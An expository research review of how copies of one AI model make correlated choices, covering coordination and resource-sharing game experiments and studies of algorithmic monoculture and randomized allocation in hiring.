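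Pairs of models that differed more on this structural measure gave the same wrong answer somewhat less often on ten unrelated tests. Differences in meaning, which were small across vendors, didn't predict fewer shared errors once the researchers held the structural measure fixed. They then picked groups of five models with the most varied structure and compared them with equally accurate groups. Per 100 questions, majority votes in the varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right ones, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 in the other groups. Extra right answers account for about two thirds of the drop in wrong ones, and an increase in votes with no majority accounts for the rest.

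## What copies do when they ought to choose differently

In most of the experiments so far, the copies were given no reason to differ. The prompt for a metaphor about time, for example, doesn't mention other copies, so it gives the model no reason to avoid the river. If a prompt says that matching answers will be penalized, the model could in principle spread its probabilities over more options, making separate draws more likely to differ. Several research teams have tested this with games that reward copies for choosing differently, or for sharing a resource that can't serve them all at once.

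### Two players and two buttons

In the simplest such game, two players each press one of two buttons at the same time. Both win if they press different buttons, and otherwise neither does. If the players follow the same deterministic rule and have the same information, they always press the same button, however clever the rule is. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trace this result to the computer scientist Dana Angluin, who proved in 1980 that identical machines without unique names can't take on different roles unless they use randomness.

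If each player tosses a fair coin instead, they win half the rounds. With two buttons, identical players who don't see each other's tosses can't do better.

The players can win nearly every round only by comparing their random numbers. Each draws a number and announces it, and the player with the higher number presses left. This fails only when they tie, about once in 1,000 rounds if the numbers have ten binary digits.

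Patil and colleagues trained small game-playing programs, not language models, on this game. Programs that shared one policy won no rounds when each took its most probable action, and 50% when each sampled its action. When the programs saw one another's random numbers and used them to rank themselves, they won every round. Random noise inside the programs, without the ranking, left the success rate at 50%. With three players and three buttons, sampling won 22% of rounds, because 6 of the 27 possible combinations have all three players on different buttons.

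A single random number that both players see doesn't help them choose differently, for the same reason that one number from a central server wouldn't spread out the chargers. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (Zhang, 2026) makes this point about anonymous agents in general and gives copies of one AI model with the same prompt as an example.

Copies of a language model with the same prompt can sample their answers separately but can't compare them. With 100 options, two copies could still differ 99% of the time, so matches should be rare when there are many options.

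### Naming a city that the other copy won't name

Ballestero and colleagues tested this by asking 16 models open questions, each of which called for an example from one of 12 categories, such as a city, a flower or a positive number. Each model answered every question 50 times, in separate runs, under each of three conditions. In the first, any valid answer was acceptable. In the second, the researchers promised the model a reward for giving the same answer as another language model, and in the third, for giving a different one. They also recruited 301 people in the United States, assigned each to one of the three conditions, and offered a possible bonus of one dollar.

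The table shows how often two answers matched, averaged over the 12 categories. Both answers come from copies of the same model, except in the first and third rows.

| | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies, average of 16 models | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models, average | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
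| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Most of the models responded to the incentive. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rate, for example, fell from 89% to 26%, while Gemma 3 did not respond. But in all three conditions, copies of each model matched one another more often than people did.

Part of the fall from 58% to 27% came from longer thinking. The two prompts with rewards included an instruction to think thoroughly, which the plain prompt lacked. When the researchers added it to the plain prompt, agreement fell from 57% to 45% in the 14 models still available. When rewarded for differing, copies of the ten models that reason before answering matched 17% of the time, compared with 44% for the other six. Reasoning may not account for the whole gap, since these were different models, but this is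 one of the few tasks where reasoning seems to have made copies noticeably less alike.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they understood the problem. According to another model that classified this reasoning, they mostly looked for an obscure answer or tried to avoid the obscure answer that others would think of. This works less well against a copy than against someone who thinks differently, because copies reason similarly and tend to arrive at the same obscure answer. Even DeepSeek-R1 gave only 19 different answers per question in its 50 runs, while 50 people gave about 30.

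Two people can name different obscure cities without either choosing at random, because the city that comes to mind depends on where someone has lived and what they have read. Different models have a similar advantage, and they matched only 8% of the time. Pairing a model with a different model instead of a copy closed about four fifths of the gap in match rates between copies and people. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that copies are alike than that people are good at random choice.

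Ballestero and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Temperature.** They reran ten models at the highest and lowest settings available. The highest setting lowered agreement in all three conditions, and the lowest raised it. Even at the highest, copies rewarded for differing still matched more often than people did. Three other models had to be left out because extreme settings made their output unintelligible.
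- **Personas.** They told each of the 50 copies to answer as a different person, with the age, sex, ethnicity, education and occupation of a real participant. The results moved closer to the human ones, but the copies still matched more often than people when they should have differed. Personas did nothing for pairs of different models in that condition.
- **Naming the opponent.** Telling a model that it faced an identical copy lowered agreement by two percentage points. Its reasoning mentioned random choice more often, but its answers hardly changed.
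- **Listing first.** They asked each model to write up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies that did this matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the main experiment.

The lists show that the models knew plenty of answers. If the copies had chosen evenly from lists of that length, they would have matched only about 2% of the time, so their choices were still biased, much as they were in the tests with digits and coin tosses. When one copy picked from a list and the other simply tried to differ, they matched 4% of the time, as rarely as two people. Giving the two copies different instructions reduced matches more than having both pick at random.

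The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have since played similar games, and their results look much better at first.

### Player 1 and Player 2

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 models play two-player games with two to ten options against copies of themselves. Each copy was told that its opponent ran the same model. In one type of game, both players gained by choosing different options. Several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 on a scale where −1 is the worst possible outcome, 0 is the result of a standard random strategy, and 1 is the best possible. The two commercial models did far better, with GPT-5.6 Luna scoring at least 0.86.

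That is too high for copies with identical prompts. Suppose every pair of different options pays equally well. Two copies that draw from the same distribution over k options must then match at least once in k games. If they score 1 when they differ and −1 when they match, their average can't exceed:

(1 − 1/k) − 1/k = 1 − 2/k

This limit is 0 for two options and 0.8 for ten, and it averages about 0.57 across the sizes in the study. Copies that split their probability between several options can't beat it either. GPT-5.6 Luna's copies therefore probably had something in their prompts that distinguished them.

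The paper doesn't establish what led the copies to choose differently. It describes them as "Players 1 and 2", but its discussion says that no player index was available to break the tie, and it doesn't print the prompts. If each copy knew its number, a model could reason that Player 1 should take the first option and Player 2 the second. A payoff table that showed each copy which side it was on would allow the same reasoning. The high scores therefore show that a model can use a difference between copies, but not that sampling supplied the difference. The open models may have had the same clue and failed to use it.

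Only the open models played Sinishaw and colleagues' team games, which split four to six copies into two teams. In one of these games, everyone's payoff fell as more copies used a resource. Eight of the 11 models did worse than the random benchmark when there were two options, and nearly all did worse when there were three.

### One letter and one digit

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a label directly. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B had to collect eight objects within ten steps. At each step, both chose an object simultaneously, without communicating. They collected both objects if they chose different ones, and nothing if they chose the same one. Both copies had instructions to look at the scene and work out how to divide the objects. The table shows how often they collected all eight.

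| What told the copies apart | T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| The labels "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| The labels "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Sampling raised the success rate from about 1% to about 12%, and a two-character label raised it to more than 90%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness can never replace a real difference between the copies.

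Random choice could do much better than this under the same rules. If both copies chose evenly among the remaining objects, they would collide with probability 1/8 when eight were left, then 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2 as each successful step removed two objects. They need four steps without a collision and have ten steps in total, so evenly random copies would succeed about 98% of the time, nearly as often as copies with labels. The copies failed because their probabilities were far from even. After a collision, both faced the same new situation and tended to make the same next choice.

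The effect of the labels also depended on the instructions. With a simpler prompt that asked for the single most useful action, copies labeled "Leader" and "Follower" succeeded only 40.7% of the time. Asking each copy to predict the other's choice and respond to it raised this to 72.7%, although the predictions were right only about 30% of the time.

Changing what the copies saw worked better than making them predict each other. When one copy received the list of objects in reverse order, the simpler prompt succeeded 94.7% of the time, because each copy tended to start at the top of its own list. But when both copies had to choose the same object, reversing one list lowered the success rate from 96.7% to zero. An operator who makes copies differ in this way has to be sure that they never need to agree.

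Repeated play gives copies another way to end up making different choices, because a difference that arises by chance can persist. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) arranged copies in a ring of three, five or 11, and in each round every copy chose one of two colors, trying to avoid its neighbors' colors. If all the copies had the same color and all switched at once, they clashed again. Each copy could see the earlier rounds and keep private notes. Copies of GPT-4.1 Nano kept clashing, scoring between 1% and 4% on a scale where 100% means the fewest possible clashes throughout. Copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 58% and 73%.

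In one run with five copies of o3, three wrote themselves notes to wait while the other two kept switching, which broke the cycle. Sampling at a temperature of 1 may have made the notes differ, but the prompts also differed, since each copy had its own identity number and its neighbors' numbers. In a small extra test, GPT-5.1 explicitly used these numbers in a rule that the copy with the lowest number should switch. There were only five runs per setting. A simple program that let each member of the ring reconsider its color with a 30% chance per round scored between 75% and 83%, coming closer to the fewest possible clashes than o3 did.

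### Three agents and one place

An electrical transformer, a server or a parking lot can serve several users but not all of them. Several copies can then make the same choice, as long as not too many do.

Take three agents and one place. If each agent independently goes with probability 1/3, the expected demand is exactly one. The place is overloaded when two or three agents go:

P(exactly two go) = 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) = 6/27

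P(all three go) = (1/3)³ = 1/27

P(overload) = 7/27, or 25.9%

The agents leave the place empty 29.6% of the time and fill it exactly 44.4% of the time. These rates depend heavily on the probability with which each agent chooses the place. If the agents tossed fair coins, they would overload it 50% of the time. For four agents and two places, a fair coin does match expected demand to capacity, and the overload rate is 5/16 (31.25%).

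Mori and Johnson compared language models with these benchmarks. In each round, three or four agents chose to go or stay. An agent won if it went and there was room, or if it stayed and there wasn't. The agents knew the capacity and the group size, and saw the attendance for the last five to ten rounds. With four agents and two places, too many agents went in 53.8% of rounds for smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and in 72.5% for larger ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both rates are well above the 31.25% benchmark.

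Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents saw the same history, reasoned about it in similar ways and moved together. That may have contributed to the overloads, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also requested places too often. An overload requires requests from at least three agents, so a 72.5% overload rate means an average of at least about 2.2 requests per round for two places. Moving together could not have produced that rate if the agents had averaged only two requests.

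Agents can overload the available places by going too often, even if their choices are uncorrelated. Four agents that independently went 74% of the time would overload two places in about 72% of rounds, compared with about 55% for agents that went 64% of the time. The gap between larger and smaller models could therefore reflect how often they went rather than how similar their choices were.

The experiments with three agents and one place show the same thing more clearly. Each group consisted of larger models that shared one personality. Agents whose prompt described them as cautious overloaded the place in 25% of rounds, compared with 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents told to follow trends, and 89% for optimists. The correlations between agents' choices were close to zero in all four groups. Three agents that independently go 80% of the time overload one place in 90% of rounds, so the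 optimists could choose almost independently and still overload it as often as they did.

The comparison between larger and smaller models has other weaknesses. The groups were tiny. Besides model size, the runs differed in the personalities they used and in whether software randomly flipped 15% of the agents' decisions. Mori and Johnson acknowledge both problems.

The 72.5% is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. They grouped agents by behavior and put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with larger models into one group of 42. Members of that group took part in an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average, so the 19 could have averaged at most about 46%, even if the other 23 never took part in one. But if overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds and each involved at least three of the four agents, the average agent must have taken part in one in at least 54%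 of rounds. Either the two results come from different runs or one of them is wrong.

Mixing different models doesn't always reduce overload. In a related experiment, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that a mixture of models increased overload when places were scarce. Whether more sophisticated agents helped or did harm depended on the ratio of capacity to population. The agents didn't know the capacity or how many others there were, so they couldn't have calculated the right probability.

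### Six good players out of eleven

A strong model may do well in such a game only while few other players use it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In each round, every agent chose side A or B, and those on the less crowded side won. The agents could all see which sides had won recently.

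A simple model predicts where the advantage should disappear. Suppose each weaker agent leans towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε. Each stronger agent recognizes the lean and takes the other side with probability q. If stronger agents make up a share f of the group, the weaker ones produce an average majority of 2ε(1 − f) per agent towards their side, and the stronger ones produce (2q − 1)f towards the other. These are equal when:

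f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

For example, f* is 25% when ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8. Above that share, the stronger agents lose because they all spot the same opportunity and make their own side the crowded one.

Each round's history pushes all the stronger agents toward the same choice, so the choices of any two of them have a correlation of (2q − 1)² over many rounds, or 0.36 in this example, even though the agents sample separately.

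In the experiment, a single copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small and uncertain advantage over the weaker model. Two or three copies had no advantage, and six did worse than the weaker agents. The advantage disappeared at a share of about 13%, close to the 14% that the formula predicted from separate measurements, though the uncertainty range for that prediction was 7% to 25%. The correlation between copies of Pro was also close to the predicted value.

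The test was small, and Chong and colleagues note that a shared rule that ignored the crowd would have produced the same reversal and correlation. The results are therefore better evidence that copies of Pro moved together than that they did so by judging the weaker agents correctly.

In another version, each agent received its own random number, which it could use or ignore. This lowered the correlation between copies of Pro at two of the three shares tested, but it didn't restore their advantage, because few of their choices followed the number. Even if every copy had used its number as a coin toss in a fixed fraction of rounds, the reversal would still have come, though at a higher share of strong agents. To prevent this, the copies would have had to randomize more often as their share grew, and they didn't know their share.

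### Nine jobs and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested more recent models in larger groups. Sixteen copies each had one job to finish before a deadline. In every round, a copy could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, and a lottery decided which jobs got through when there were too many.

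In one test, copies of GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 copies chose server A, the ten whose jobs A had rejected all moved to B, and the eight still unfinished all went back to A. The counts had given every copy the same reason to move at the same time. When the researchers hid the counts, most of the rejected copies tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

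In the main experiment, server A had just recovered from a failure, but the outdated official status report still showed it as unavailable. Nine copies had jobs left and one round to finish them. The researchers showed all nine a record of a successful request to A. At most eight jobs could finish, for example if seven copies chose A and two chose B. If all nine chose A, only six jobs would finish, and any one copy could have raised its chance of success from two thirds to certainty by switching to B.

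The table gives the results for copies that also knew A would stay available once repaired. The numbers of finished jobs are calculated from the published rates of missed deadlines. The compact and expanded reports gave the same capacities, but the expanded one added details such as when each server had last been checked.

| | Share choosing A | Jobs finished, out of a possible 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, either report | 100% | 6.0 |
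| GPT-6 Luna, expanded report | 98% | 6.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, compact report | 74% | 7.3 |
| Nine independent draws at the best probability | 74% | 7.4 |
| Central assignment | 78% | 8.0 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the same answer every time, in 24 groups of nine. Across these experiments, sampling worked best for GPT-6 Luna with the compact report. Its copies chose A 74% of the time, almost exactly the probability an engineer would have picked, and by sampling separately they finished nearly as many jobs as independent choices allow. This seems to have been luck, because no one had set that probability, and nearly all the copies chose A when the same report was laid out differently. Someone who tested only the compact report would have had no warning that the layout mattered so much.

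All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused after seeing the success record. They then added a number to each copy's prompt without explaining it. In some groups all the copies had the same number, and in others each had a different one. Every number appeared equally often in both arrangements. When copies of GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had different numbers, they spread their requests over the two servers and more jobs finished, although the overall share of copies choosing each server barely changed.

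The result makes sense if a model treats some numbers as a reason to choose A and others as a reason to choose B. Copies given the same number then tend to choose the same server, while copies given different numbers split between the two. The average choice is the same in both cases, and only the correlation between copies differs.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, a group of reasoning models had to get a certain share of its members to take part in a task. When all the copies received the same identifier, they applied the same threshold rule to it and all made the same choice. When each copy received its own random number, the group did about as well as it would have if the copies had chosen independently.

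## When many copies judge the same people

When employers judge applicants with copies of the same model, an applicant rejected by one employer may be rejected by all of them. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. This reliance can hurt the employers as well as the applicants.

### Two firms and one ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzes two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms take turns in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

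Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for the human evaluators and about 2.17 for the algorithm, a human ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

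| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each gets 61.8 instead of the 62.1 it would get if both used their own evaluators. When the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, while a second evaluator would often have noticed the mistake.

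Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided two conditions hold. First, when two separate rankings have different candidates at the top, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its second candidate. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models don't. In one case with 15 candidates, the second firm did better with the shared ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

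The losses in their examples are small. One is about 4%, and in an example with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. An algorithm that is much more accurate than the evaluators leaves the firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly when firms respond strategically to a shared ranking instead of following it.

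### Whether a new sample is a second opinion

If both firms used copies of one language model, each firm would get its own ranking, as with the human evaluators. But unlike the evaluators' scores, which vary around each candidate's true value, the copies' scores would vary around the model's average score for that candidate. A copy's score is the true value plus an error from the weights, which all copies share, and an error from sampling.

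Separate draws can offset only the error that sampling introduces, which averaging many runs or taking a large vote would also remove. If the model undervalues people with unusual careers, it does so at both firms. A second human evaluator, by contrast, may know something that the model doesn't.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under the Plackett–Luce model, the second firm does equally well with the shared ranking and with a new one of the same accuracy. The model fills each place in a ranking by drawing from the remaining candidates with the softmax formula, which also turns a language model's scores into token probabilities. Once the first firm has taken the top candidate, the next name on the shared list is therefore already a random draw from the rest, with the same probabilities that a new ranking would use.

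A language model would rank this way if each candidate's name were one token and the scores stayed fixed as it wrote the list. But it recomputes the scores after every name, so the match is approximate.

### Five applications

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the quality of the people hired. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look instead at what happens to each applicant. Their term outcome homogenization describes the same people getting a bad result from every decision-maker, and they measure it with a ratio:

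homogenization = share of people whom everyone rejects / product of the separate rejection rates

The denominator is the share expected if the decisions were independent across the whole population. A ratio of 1 matches that expectation, and a higher ratio means rejections fall on the same people more often than expected.

Suppose people apply to five employers that all use copies of one model, and each employer rejects 50% of applicants on average. The copies sample separately, so an applicant who has a probability p of rejection at each employer is rejected by all five with probability p⁵. The share of all applicants rejected by all five is the average of p⁵ across applicants.

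| Chance of rejection at each employer | Share whom all five reject | Homogenization ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 3% | 1 |
| 70% for half, 30% for the others | 9% | 2.7 |
| 80% for half, 20% for the others | 16% | 5.2 |
| 95% for half, 5% for the others | 39% | 12.4 |
| 100% for half, 0% for the others | 50% | 16 |

For any given applicant, every draw in the table is independent. The ratio rises because p varies from person to person, just as variation between price notices made the chargers' errors correlated. Separate sampling can't bring the ratio below 1, because the average of p⁵ is never less than the fifth power of the average p.

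Sampling helps somewhat in the 95/5 case, since a model with fixed verdicts would shut out 50% of applicants instead of 39%. But someone with a 95% chance of rejection each time needs 14 applications for an even chance of at least one acceptance.

The ratio doesn't show whether the rejections were mistakes. As Bommasani and colleagues note, every law firm can justifiably turn away someone who hasn't passed the bar exam.

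### Shared data and shared models

*Picking on the Same Person* also tests whether systems with common components fail the same people more often. A failure here is a wrong prediction, not a rejection. One set of models used US census records to predict whether a person had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. The models for the three tasks learned either from the same people's records or from separate random samples of the same population.

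Sharing the records generally raised the homogenization ratio but left the models' error rates almost unchanged, so a check of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. The effect shrank as the samples grew. The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so a test for group bias can overlook people who fail under every model.

The second test concerned foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. Bommasani and colleagues expected systems built on the same foundation model to fail the same people more often than systems built separately. They were surprised to find the opposite when the tasks were to detect earrings and necklaces in pictures of celebrities. Models trained from scratch had a higher ratio than models built on CLIP, a shared image model. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models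 built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity pictures.

Among the systems built on CLIP, those that left its weights unchanged had a higher ratio than those that adjusted all of them. The same was true in tests with a language model. But a method that adjusted less than 0.1% of the language model's weights produced about the same ratio as adjusting all of them, so the number of shared weights is a poor guide to how often systems fail together. These experiments adapted models to different tasks, whereas copies of one language model that screen applicants for the same job share both the task and all their weights.

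Commercial systems from different companies also fail together. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three speech-recognition services on spoken digits. Their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings. They all failed on 12.9%, nearly five times as many.

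When a system improved, it seldom fixed errors that the other systems also made. Across the paper's eleven datasets, these shared errors made up 27% of the errors an improving system could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. Human judges aren't necessarily independent either. In a comparison on pictures of skin conditions, the dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models'.

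### Four million real applications

The same research group later obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by how they play online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers. The company had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so some positions shared a model. It also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. On average, the models recommended against 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

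Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If every decision had been independent with a 42% chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 3%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and the models rejected 4% of them, about 20 people, from all ten. The researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed rates.

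These models always give the same answer to the same input, so the team could calculate what would have happened if applicants had applied elsewhere. Even the least successful of the 939 people in this test would have passed 52 of the 495 models. In a simulation where people applied to jobs related to their actual choices, the share who failed everywhere fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

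For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants who got no reply from any company was close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore come from centralized screening.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier experiment deliberately made its fictitious applicants about equally appealing, so their chances varied little from person to person, as in the first row of the table above. Real applicants differ in ability, and even separate employers would tend to reject the same weak ones. The pymetrics study had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so it can't separate this effect from shared mistakes. It does show that one company's models can give people far fewer real chances than the number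 of applications they submit.

### Language models that read CVs

Evidence on language models is more recent and mostly concerns how stable their judgments are. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote several versions of each applicant's resume with the same qualifications but different wording, structure and polish. Across six setups with open models, decisions changed with the presentation. Several models recognized strong candidates better when given the format from their chat training, but this didn't remove the instability.

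The order of the resumes also affects the models' judgments. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four models compared pairs of resumes, and all four chose the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. When the models ranked four candidates, their rankings depended on the order in which they read the candidates.

This instability can give an applicant a second chance if its cause varies between employers. An awkwardly formatted resume goes to every employer, so a model that scores that format lower penalizes the applicant each time. But an applicant's place in the pile often just happens to differ between employers, so the order effect can vary even at temperature zero.

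Models may differ partly because they use a scale differently. *Can AI Judge You?* found that suitable cutoffs on a 100-point scale ranged from 53 for one model to 73 for another. Two employers using different models with the same pass mark could therefore reject very different numbers of people, even if the models ranked everyone identically.

Some models barely distinguish between candidates. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate. When 12 models answered the hiring questions themselves, all but two gave very similar answers. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, even a mix of models left far more applicants without an interview than independent decisions would have.

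### The case for a lottery

If token sampling doesn't spread opportunities well, employers could randomize on purpose. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases its argument on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. Broome holds that people can have a claim to a good because they need or deserve it. When there isn't enough for everyone, giving each claimant a chance partly respects the claims that can't be met. People with stronger claims should get better chances, but a slightly weaker claim shouldn't reduce someone's chance to zero.

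Their second argument is that an algorithm's ranking of two similar applicants may depend on which records happened to be in its training data. If every employer treats that ranking as certain, one doubtful judgment decides all the applications.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 1% chance, it would be wrong to let the second patient win by luck. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and assigns the rest at random among people near the cutoff.

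Suppose five employers share a ranking of 1,000 applicants and each has 250 interviews to offer. Without a lottery, the same 250 people get all the interviews and 750 get none. Suppose instead that each employer interviews the top 125 and draws the other 125 at random from the next 250. If the employers draw separately, someone in that middle group has a 50% chance at each employer and only a 3% chance of missing all five, so the number of people without any interview falls to about 633. It would stay at 750 if all five employers used the same draw.

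Randomizing means that some lower-ranked people replace higher-ranked ones. In simulations with a similar design, Jain and colleagues found that when there were more than two decision-makers, randomizing reduced the share of people excluded everywhere by more than 20% while lowering the expected benefit to the decision-maker by about 2%. In real Swiss unemployment data, randomizing half the places near the cutoff lowered the success rate of the selections by only about 0.8%.

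Another version bases the odds on uncertainty. It trains 11 models on different samples of the data, accepts everyone whom all 11 would select, and gives everyone else a chance that depends on how many of the models would select them. For one type of model, this randomized about a third of the places with a loss of 0.2%.

Sampling from a language model doesn't serve the same purpose. In the 95/5 example, everyone has some chance of acceptance, but the odds come from token probabilities that nobody has checked against the applicants' claims or the real uncertainty about them. Jain and colleagues make a similar point about inconsistent human judges, whose variation can still concentrate bad results on disadvantaged groups. They also limit the proposal to scarce goods, because deciding criminal verdicts by lot would be unfair.

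Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt the moral argument because job applicants usually differ in merit, and fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. They point out that Broome finds weighted lotteries plausible for unequal claims but gives no argument for them.

Even if Broome is right, more randomness isn't always fairer. If the ideal chances for two people are 90% and 10%, simply giving the job to the first comes closer to the ideal than tossing a coin. This is a good objection to careless randomization, but a weaker one against a partial lottery among people whom the evidence barely distinguishes.

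### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan also question whether monoculture excludes more people. Raghavan helped start the debate as a co-author of the two-firm model. Suppose 1,000 people apply to five employers with 100 jobs each, and the employers hire one after another. If they share a ranking, the highest-ranked person one firm doesn't hire becomes the next firm's first choice. Whether or not the employers share a ranking, 500 people end up without jobs.

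The five-employer table seems to contradict this. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 969 get at least one acceptance if everyone faces a 50% chance of rejection at each employer, and about 613 do if half face a 95% chance and half face 5%. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms help more people when every employer hires anyone above a fixed score, but they object that this comparison assumes more jobs in one case than in the other. If each acceptance in the table were a job offer and there were only 500 jobs, 500 people would be out of work in both cases.

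Their objection doesn't apply if being accepted means getting an interview. Each employer interviews about 500 people in either case, for 2,500 interviews in all, and one person can attend five of them. Only the distribution of interviews differs, and the model's uneven probabilities really do leave 39% of people without one.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though they grant that it can bring practice and confidence. They also argue that people who fail the screening can still have had a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance when the season began. So part of the disagreement is about what counts as exclusion, and we can't settle that by calculation.

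It also matters who goes without a job. Hedden and Raghavan show that if nothing is known about the algorithms, a particular person is as likely to be left out under a shared ranking as under separate ones. With three candidates and two jobs, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out either way. But employers usually know something about a model they have tested, and the 95/5 example assumes that the model strongly favors some people.

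Suppose everyone applies again the next year with the same chances. In the 95/5 case, 30% of all applicants get no interview in either year, compared with 0.1% if everyone faces 50%. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience, but someone who can't get a first interview may find it hard to gain that experience. They add that separate algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each picks only its top choice, B misses out, and still does if both firms reverse their lists. This example doesn't show that repeated exclusion is as likely with separate algorithms as with a shared one.

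The argument from a fixed number of places doesn't cover every decision. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if all film awards used the same ranking, one actor could win everything. A fraud filter can block any number of customers, so the table applies to it directly.

They take the effect on information more seriously. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate judgments led to better hires than one equally accurate shared judgment, and pooling all the separate judgments into one shared score did slightly better still. Pooling many samples from one language model wouldn't have the same benefit, because the samples contain no new information about the candidates.

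Sampling might help with another problem they describe. If every employer always picks whoever currently looks best, nobody discovers that the algorithm undervalues some people. If sampling leads a model to accept 5% of the people it undervalues, employers get some evidence of the mistake, provided they track how those people perform.

### What fresh random seeds can't supply

A vendor could instead try to build several predictors that make different mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask how far this is possible when all the predictors must learn from one dataset. They study the chance that all k predictors are wrong about the same person.

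If five predictors each learned from their own dataset and each had a 10% chance of misjudging a certain person, all five would misjudge that person only 0.001% of the time. If they share one dataset, the chance depends on the source of the error. Training usually involves random choices determined by a seed. If most seeds lead to the right answer on the shared data, training each predictor with a different seed makes it much less likely that all five will misjudge the person. If the data are misleading about that person, most seeds lead to the same mistake.

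If a qualified group makes up 1% of applicants, a dataset of 300 people has about a 5% chance of including none of them. All five predictors may then reject members of the group, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified applicants, and new seeds can't supply that information. With 600 people, the chance of missing the group falls to about 0.24%, and with 900 to about 0.01%.

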